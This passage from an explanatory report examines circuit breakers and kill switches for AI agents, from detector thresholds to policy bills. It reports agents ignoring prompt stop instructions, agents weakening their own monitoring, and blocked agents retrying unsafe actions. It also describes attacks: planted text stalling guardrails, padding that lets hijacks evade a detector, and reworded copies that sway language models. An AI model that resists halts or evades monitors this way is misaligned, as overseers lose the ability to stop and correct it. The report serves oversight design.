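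False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each action has a 1% chance of a false stop, a task of 50 actions has about a 40% chance of at least one. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes. Independent flags would have produced a figure of about 69%, but the flags tended to cluster in the same episodes.

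In the first example, each true stop comes with about 11 false ones. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if a corrupt item would do more than 11 times as much harm as a false stop. An automatic recheck that takes a few seconds easily meets this condition. Halting for an hour each time is impossible, because a hundred one-hour halts would not fit in a day. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle.

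Another option is to check only the decisions that matter most, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests. If 500 of the 10,000 items are payment requests and they include five of the corrupt ones, the same detector produces 4.5 true stops and 5 false ones. Nearly half the stops are now justified, though the other five corrupt items go unchecked.

### When two detectors must agree

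Requiring two independent detectors to agree gives

0.9² × 10 ≈ 8 true stops and 0.01² × 9,990 ≈ 1 false one.

This gives up one true stop to remove 99 false ones, but only if the detectors really are independent. Suppose the second detector simply repeats the first one's verdict in a share s of cases. The rate of joint false alarms is then

0.01 × (s + 0.01 × (1 − s)).

| Share of repeated verdicts | True stops a day | False stops a day |
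|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 11 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 50 |
| All | 9 | 100 |

Even a 10% overlap in the detectors' errors multiplies the false stops by 11, much as a shared fault undermines voting among sensors. Copied sources create this overlap. If two websites reprint the same wrong share price from one agency, two detectors that each check a different site will both reject the correct price.

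Detectors built on language models are likely to make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models acting as judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. A text detector is better paired with a check that measures something else, such as how much the agent has spent.

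Copies do the opposite kind of harm when an agent treats agreement as permission to act. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copies are and how strongly they sway language models. They linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet, and their sample probably missed many more. They then gave four older language models false claims about invented people, and the table shows the share each model accepted.

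| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

Not every model counts copies this way. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave exact repeats much less weight. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim once the wording varied, and a forger can use a language model to reword copies at almost no cost.

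The remedy is to count the origins of a claim instead of the outlets that report it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test that traces each source's evidence to its origin and counts two reports based on one press release as one source. Metales and colleagues grouped suspected copies and showed the model one report from each group. Without this step, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied claims and 14% of the reworded ones, but 34% when the rewriter had added invented details. Outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying one another would still look independent.

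### Where should the trigger sit?

An agent can ignore a stop instruction in its prompt. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, told agents to halt while they were checking a server. Two OpenAI models carried on in all 40 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials. In a later test with six models, the instruction alone stopped them 23% of the time, whereas a program that ended the run as soon as the halt message appeared worked in all 120 trials. The program was bound to work because it didn't need the model to cooperate.

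*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains why a circuit breaker can work outside the model. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account does the sending. A breaker in that program can refuse the request regardless of the reasoning that produced it. Agents have already weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in October 2026, so the breaker's rule must sit where the agent cannot change it.

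The signal that triggers a pause must also come from outside the model. *AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026) describes a trading prototype with fixed gates that reject any order above $500 or with a stop-loss more than 2% from the entry price. These gates work no matter how persuasive the model's argument is. Another gate requires a confidence of at least 60%, but the model reports its own confidence. Zheng and colleagues found that stated confidence was almost useless for predicting whether an action was safe. Their version check let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the version number, and in none when the surrounding software recorded it.

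The pause function in ordinary agent software may not stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five let a person approve an action in advance, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. For example, an agent might email a customer to confirm a refund while still waiting for approval to issue it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs designed to expose the problem. It did not happen in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made one change at a time, but someone could cause it deliberately by planting an instruction.

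Khan built a separate gate that every action must pass through. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. But it protects only the routes that lead through it, so an agent that also has a password that works without the gate can bypass it.

A breaker should also work when its supervisor fails. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a lease, a permission that lapses after ten seconds unless the supervisor renews it. In an attack on 16 agents running scientific simulations, all 16 paused within eight seconds, when their leases ran out. In another test, the system removed only the agent that the researchers had tampered with. With leases, however, a fault in the supervisor also stops every healthy agent.

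Equipment often needs a faster response than a language model can give. In *Agentic RDZ* (2026), an agent manages radio transmitters to keep them from interfering with satellite receivers. The agent took a median of 74 seconds to detect interference, decide what to do, act and check the result. A fixed rule that bypasses the agent has a deadline of 0.2 seconds. The fast path that Wang and Saxena tested for trading agents divides the work in the same way.

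A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues found that models repeated an unsafe action after 48% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed, but after 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and the current value. A clear message therefore reduces the number of unsafe retries, but the breaker must still block the rest.

### Degrees of stopping

A breaker with several levels of response can use a sensitive trigger without halting all work at every false alarm.

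| Response | What the agent can still do | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Everything except use the suspect item | One odd value |
| Slow down | Act, but less often | A burst of activity |
| Ask for approval | Prepare actions for a person to release | An unusually large payment |
| Read-only mode | Read and report, but change nothing | Two feeds that disagree |
| Full stop | Nothing | Signs that someone has hijacked the agent |

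An agent in read-only mode can still take in planted instructions, and its request for a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site. A full stop is therefore better than read-only mode for a suspected hijacking.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2025, applies this idea to a whole economy of agents. Its triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and a jump in how fast agents create new tools. Besides the rate limits and pause of non-essential activity described in the first section, it proposes raising transaction costs for particular agents or parts of the market. Each halt automatically triggers analysis of the anomaly, and full operation resumes once the anomaly is classified and, if necessary, under control. The system must also track any work that an agent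 hands to others, so that a stop reaches that work too.

The proposal sets no thresholds and reports no tests. Its restart rule has no time limit, so an anomaly that nobody can explain might keep agents idle indefinitely. Someone would also have to decide in advance which activity is essential.

*Distributional AGI Safety* expects advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so it recommends triggers that change and stay secret. Secret triggers are harder to game, but they also make coordination harder. In 2024, data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time, partly because nobody had matched their settings to the grid's. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the main limits, so that honest owners can plan for them, and keep some other checks secret.

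### Closed, open and half-open

To restart, the software circuit breaker from the first section waits for a timer to run out, then moves from open to half-open and tries a few requests before it returns to closed, its normal state. Microsoft's *circuit breaker* guidance adds that the timer can start at a few seconds and grow to a few minutes if the fault persists.

Programmers designed this pattern for services that fail visibly. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, answers the title question of *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* with "maybe", depending on the problem. A broken server usually returns an error or nothing, but a corrupted feed returns an answer, which the breaker would count as a success. For an AI agent, the half-open state therefore needs an independent way to tell whether each trial went well. For example, an invoice-paying agent could propose payments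 without sending them while a person compares each one with the original contract.

The number of trials also matters. If a feed is still wrong 20% of the time, it passes n trials in a row with probability 0.8ⁿ. That is 51% for three trials and 11% for ten, and it falls below 1% at 21 trials.

### False text and slow drift

A range check can't show whether a sentence is true. Suppose the invoice-paying agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. The account number is valid, the amount is normal and the tone is polite. To check the claim, the agent needs a source that the sender doesn't control, such as a phone call to the number already on file. *OrchestraBench* (2026) supports giving a model something to compare with. In its tests, a language model kept many hidden errors from spreading, mostly because it had received a trusted earlier value rather than because it detected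 the errors unaided. If no independent source exists, the owner can still limit the damage by capping the first payment to any new account.

Checks that compare each value with the last one miss slow drift. If a supplier raises its price by 2% a month, a check that allows 5% never trips, and after two years the company is paying 61% more. A check that allows 5% above the contract price would trip in the third month. Market-wide halts have the same advantage over moving price bands, because they measure price changes from a fixed reference.

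A threshold that adjusts itself to recent data can drift in the same way. The design in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) falls back on cautious fixed thresholds when its learned ones become unstable, a possible sign of poisoned data. This fallback should help against sudden manipulation, but an attacker who alters the data gradually may never cause enough instability to trigger it.

### Tripping the breaker on purpose

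An attacker who cannot make an agent do harm may still be able to stop it working. Suppose the invoice-paying agent halts for an hour after five rejected invoices. A rival could keep it offline all day with 120 fake invoices. If each halt lasts twice as long as the one before, the attack is easier, because 25 fake invoices cause five halts totaling 31 hours.

The best defence is to narrow the breaker's scope. The breaker could block the sender of the fake invoices and let the agent keep processing everyone else's. An attacker who can invent new senders would get around that, so invoices from unknown senders could go to a separate queue with its own breaker.

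Attackers can also overload the detector. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes a language-model guardrail produce long chains of reasoning, slowing agents by a factor of up to 148. A time limit on the guardrail prevents this, but the designer must decide what happens when it expires. Letting the action through would allow attackers to bypass the guardrail by stalling it, so irreversible actions should wait while harmless ones continue.

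An attacker who can influence the signal a detector uses may be able to evade the detector. The hijacked-agent detector that scored 88% relied partly on the length of the text that tools returned. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the share of hijacked sessions the detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the longer texts would still have hijacked an agent.

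### Tasks left half done

A sudden stop can leave a task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting would. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that even a correct stop mid-task is a failure for the user. In 2018, for example, an exchange's limit blocked Citigroup's sale but not, in the end, the matching purchase.

An agent may be unable to determine whether its action succeeded. If a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, gone through or still be in progress. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice. An idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise and ignore a repeated request, reduces that risk, but only if the bank supports such keys and the key hasn't expired. Asking the bank whether it has made the payment isn't conclusive either, because a payment it hasn't made yet might still go through.

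*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether a planning program could help language models recover from such situations. The models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with the planner's advice and 9 without it. The researchers gave the planner a list of everything that could have happened, which real systems often lack. In a separate test without language models, simpler rules completed as many tasks as the planner, so an elaborate planner may not be necessary.

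Some steps can be reversed by a paired action, as when a refund follows a payment. Database engineers call this arrangement a saga, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies it to agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that some actions have no such pair and that reversal gets harder when several agents act at once. It helps to leave irreversible steps until last and to let the agent stop between steps instead of during one.

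*Bounded Autonomy* reserves 10% of the agent's token budget for recovery and allows at most three recovery attempts. Without this reserve, an agent that stopped because it had used up its budget could not repair anything.

### Memory after a restart

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and a restart does not remove false notes. If the invoice-paying agent has saved a fraudster's account number as the supplier's, it will use that number again when it resumes.

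Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory helps only if the copy is older than the error. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors usually entered long before anyone could see the failure, so the last copy before the stop would often contain the error. Even restoring the state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

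A restored agent also loses its memory of what it did after the copy was made, but those actions are not undone. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines this mismatch. The invoice-paying agent might pay a bill again because it has no memory of the first payment. The owner should therefore compare the agent's memory with the bank's record of payments before restarting it.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back. It recommends linking every outside action to the record that justified it. An owner who discovered the fraudster's account number could then delete the note, list every payment that relied on it, and ask the bank to recall those payments before letting the agent send any more.

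## Who should be able to halt AI agents, and how widely?

An AI agent's owner can stop it quickly and with little disruption, but cannot see what thousands of similar agents are doing. A stock exchange can see their combined effect on prices, but its halts also stop people and agents that are working properly. The company that supplies a language model can switch off every agent that uses it, and in June 2026 one company did so after a government order. British and American officials discussed broader shutdown mechanisms for much of that year, but most of the proposals are still bills or subjects of research.

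### Who pays when the threshold is wrong?

A firm bears most of the loss from a false stop, because its own agent stands idle, but it may bear only part of the harm from a missed one. If a trading agent sells into a panic, its owner loses money, but so do other people who have to sell at the lower price. The firm therefore has a reason to set its threshold for halting the agent too loosely. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, raised this concern about AI agents in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). It said firms' private incentives might not reflect wider harms such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements.

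A regulator may halt agents too readily, because the public blames it for a crash it failed to stop, while few people notice the trades that a needless halt prevented.

The share-trading agent from the first section gives a rough idea of the size of these biases. Its readings follow a bell curve, and readings during a fault average 2.5 standard deviations higher. Suppose that the best threshold, counting everybody's costs, is 2 standard deviations. At that point, a slightly looser setting would save as much in false trips as it would cost in missed ones. If the firm bears only a share φ of the harm from a missed trip, it reaches that balance at a threshold higher by

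ln(1/φ) / 2.5

standard deviations. For a firm that bears a tenth of the harm, the increase is about 0.9. A regulator that counts only a tenth of the cost of false stops would lower the threshold by the same amount.

| Who sets the threshold | Threshold, in standard deviations | False trips per day | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the costs | 2.0 | 9 | 31% |
| A firm that bears a tenth of the harm | 2.9 | 0.7 | 66% |
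| A regulator that counts a tenth of the cost of false stops | 1.1 | 55 | 8% |

Real firms do not always lean towards loose settings. Knight Capital bore most of the damage from its runaway program, so it had strong reason to want a working breaker, but it didn't have one. The owners of the data centres that disconnected from the US grid in 2024 and 2026 had a reason to choose sensitive settings, because a false trip mainly caused problems for the grid. Exchanges have mixed motives, since they earn fees only while people trade.

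Fines can make a firm bear more of the harm. British regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million for its 2022 error, more than the $48 million it lost on the trades. But a fine comes years later, and only if a regulator finds the fault. Regulators could instead prescribe the limits. The US market access rule and the EU's RTS 6 require firms to have limits but largely let them choose the numbers.

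### Four scopes for a halt

| What stops | Who can see the problem | Who can act | How fast | What breaks if the stop is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its owner, from the agent's own actions | The owner or a broker | Milliseconds, if automatic | One task, perhaps left half done |
| One firm's agents | The firm's risk staff and its broker | The firm, its broker or an exchange | Seconds, if somebody is watching | Clients' orders and the firm's hedges |
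| Every agent on one model version | The model provider, in part | The provider, perhaps on a government's order | Probably minutes, once somebody decides | Every customer's work, including work unrelated to the fault |
| A whole market | The exchange, from prices | The exchange | About a second, if automatic | Everyone's ability to sell, and a price that other markets rely on |

The narrowest halt that contains the fault does the least damage. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) recommend first identifying where an incident comes from and the least disruptive way to stop it. Officials then need to know who controls the relevant switch, how to reach them, and how to check that the stop worked. Stopping an agent that has escaped its operator's control may require different companies to use several broader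 switches at once.

A false headline is harder to contain because nobody sees all of its effects. Suppose 400 agents each sell 300 shares, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Each owner sees one ordinary sale. A broker may see hundreds of sales without knowing that they all came from the same model. The model provider may notice hundreds of agents reading the same story, but not whether their orders went through. The exchange sees the price fall, but the fall is too slow to trigger its five-minute pause.

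Labeling each order with the model behind it would let a broker or exchange block one model's orders while everyone else traded. This would be a modest extension of RTS 6, which already requires firms to trace every order to an algorithm. It would work best when only one model is at fault. If the 400 agents were split evenly among three models, and agents on all three sold in response to the headline, blocking one model would still leave about 267 selling. In the simulation, 200 DeepSeek agents were enough to cause a crash in 92% of runs.

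Payment systems are another place to intervene. Denton (2025) argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that these systems could provide practical and reversible "chokepoints" for controlling autonomous systems. For example, a bank could hold an invoice-paying agent's payments for an hour and then release them, without access to the model. This is attractive because delaying a payment does far less harm than making a mistaken one. But it covers only agents that spend money, and only while they spend it through a bank or similar company.

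### The model provider's switch

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

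A person made this decision, so it was more a kill switch than a circuit breaker, but it still had a trigger and a scope. The trigger was a reported weakness in the model's safeguards, and the government had published no threshold for how serious such a weakness must be. The order concerned foreigners, but the halt also cut off American customers, probably because Anthropic could not quickly separate the two groups. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers had something to switch to.

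The government first let a selected group of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Letting a few users back first resembles the half-open state of a software breaker, but customers could not have known in advance what would end the halt, or when.

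Switching off a model does not undo what its agents have already done. A trading agent's pending orders stay at the exchange until the owner or broker cancels them. The agent also keeps its shares, and any stop-loss that runs in separate software keeps working. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, automatic sales at a 3% loss made the price fall by more than half in most runs. A provider that halted a popular trading model during a fall could therefore leave stop-losses running with nothing to override them.

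The halt may also push work onto other providers. Suppose three equal providers each run at 75% of capacity, and customers' software switches to another provider's model when one fails. If one provider halts, demand on each of the other two rises to 112.5% of capacity. Some requests to them would then fail too, much as power lines overload when a neighbouring line disconnects.

A model provider is a single point of failure whether or not it has a formal halt switch, because an ordinary outage has the same effect as a mistaken halt. The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of one supplier disrupting many firms. Owners of important agents therefore need a tested way to work without the model. That plan would also make a deliberate halt less disruptive, and so easier for a provider to justify.

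Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to run an agent on their own computers, where neither the model's developer nor any other provider can halt it. The committee warns that these models are improving and that users can easily remove their safeguards. A broker's limits or an exchange's halt would still affect such an agent, because they apply to the orders it places.

A provider's switch also needs protection from misuse, because a thief, a careless employee or a government with a weak case could use it to stop thousands of businesses. A provider's emergency halt could, for example, lapse after 24 hours unless a second body, such as a court, had seen the evidence and renewed it. This time limit would serve those businesses better than requiring a public vote before a restart, as the lending program Venus did, because a vote would prolong a needless halt.

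### What British officials have proposed

In her June speech, Breeden came closer than any other official to proposing a circuit breaker for AI agents. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank's simulation work, along with whether agents could have public policy goals built into their objectives. She did not suggest a trigger or a threshold. A price trigger would duplicate the existing market-wide halts, so a new breaker would need some way to detect that AI models were at fault.

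Breeden also doubted that people could approve every action an agent takes, and a simple calculation supports her. A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision can review 960 in an eight-hour day. The share-trading agent can place up to 390 orders a day, and at that rate 10,000 such agents would need about 4,000 reviewers. Human approval remains practical for rare and expensive actions.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, published an article about advanced AI on September 30. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, presented it as a call for a kill switch, but the passages quoted by Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, are less specific. Bailey worried that self-improving models could form a closed loop outside society's control. He wanted rigorous tests before and after a model's release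 to make sure that "intervention is both possible and effective". That implies some means of stopping a model, but leaves open who would control it and what would trigger it. He thought formal regulation might follow later but was the wrong place to start.

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned more specifically that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). These dangers call for different controls. A halt can interrupt a sudden fall in prices, but it worsens a shortage of buyers while trading is stopped. Agents that quietly collude to keep prices high may never trip a breaker.

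The full committee has been more cautious. In its November judgements on AI, it asked for access controls, monitoring and outside testing, but proposed no new halt. It also judged that Britain's regime for critical third parties, which lets regulators oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on, would only partially address some of the risks from advanced AI. From March 18, 2027, firms will have to report, in a common format, which outside suppliers they rely on. That should help regulators work out how many firms would stop if one provider did, which they need to know before anyone orders a halt.

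The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The article's title quotes the objection that a British switch would not stop systems built in the US. This objection applies to self-improving models but less to trading agents, because a British exchange can refuse orders wherever the model behind them runs.

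### Proposals in the US and the EU

The most detailed American plan is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put forward in July. It would require large AI providers to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off users, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could order a halt after a "covered incident", and ignoring the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

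The bill defines a covered incident in several ways, with widely varying thresholds. Unintended conduct by a model counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The simulated crash with 400 agents might not meet that test, since the agents' owners lost only about $600,000 in total. But a "loss-of-control scenario" counts regardless of how much harm it causes, and that includes any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a single invoice-paying agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email.

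The department would have to make its order proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the worst overreactions. When writing its rules, it would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or returning customers to an earlier version. The process for lifting a halt is the weakest part. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department has five days to reply, and the halt continues in the meantime. If the department doesn't reply, the request fails and the company must go to court. The bill sets no time limit on the order and lists no conditions for lifting it.

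Such an order would also come too late for a flash crash, because the department must first consult two other parts of the government. It is better suited to a fault that lasts for days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI. In September, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, one of several proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues list.

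If a provider refused to act, the government could not count on cutting the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Officials might not know which building to disconnect, and data centres have backup power, which kept sites running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for specifying who decides on a halt but not how to carry it out. The criticism only partly applies to Lieu's bill, which would require providers to build the means to halt and let officials inspect to confirm that a halt had happened.

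Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping halfway can be worse than carrying on. However, the article concerns one system at a time, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and critical infrastructure but not share trading. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses.

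| Measure | Who or what it can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule and EU RTS 6 | One firm's orders | Binding, whatever software places the orders |
| Price bands and market-wide halts | One share, or the US stock market | Binding, and not specific to AI |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | One high-risk AI system | Adopted law, with a later start date proposed |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | A large provider's model | A bill |
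| California's executive order | Not yet settled | An order to advance the creation of a switch |
| Breeden's market-wide guardrails | All trading, or part of it | Under study |
| Bailey's call for effective intervention | Advanced models in general | A governor's opinion |

### The case for relying on existing rules

A broker's size limit works the same way whether a person, a simple program or a language model places the order. General trading rules therefore already cover much of what an AI agent can do wrong, and they don't go out of date when the technology changes. The Financial Policy Committee supported this approach in March. It had found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. One main reason was that firms thought such systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk, which suggests their incentives are not always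 as poor as the committee feared.

That evidence, however, comes from financial firms, not from individual investors who give an agent control of a brokerage account. The committee also expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, and asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to study agents in payments and markets. Existing rules either check one firm's orders or take effect only after the price has moved far enough, so they can miss several hundred small accounts acting on one false story.

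A broad halt has dangers too. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when using it would be justified. Even if they did, stopping every agent would remove buyers as well as sellers. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a program that sells 200 shares a second lowers the price by about $2.50. If half of the value traders who buy those shares were AI agents and a halt removed them, the same program would lower the price by $5, enough to count as a flash crash by the simulation's definition.

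Stopping AI agents from selling, but not from buying, would avoid this. But if the bad news were true, the agents' owners would be stuck with their holdings while everyone else could still sell. Owners who expected such a halt would have a reason to tell their agents to sell early.
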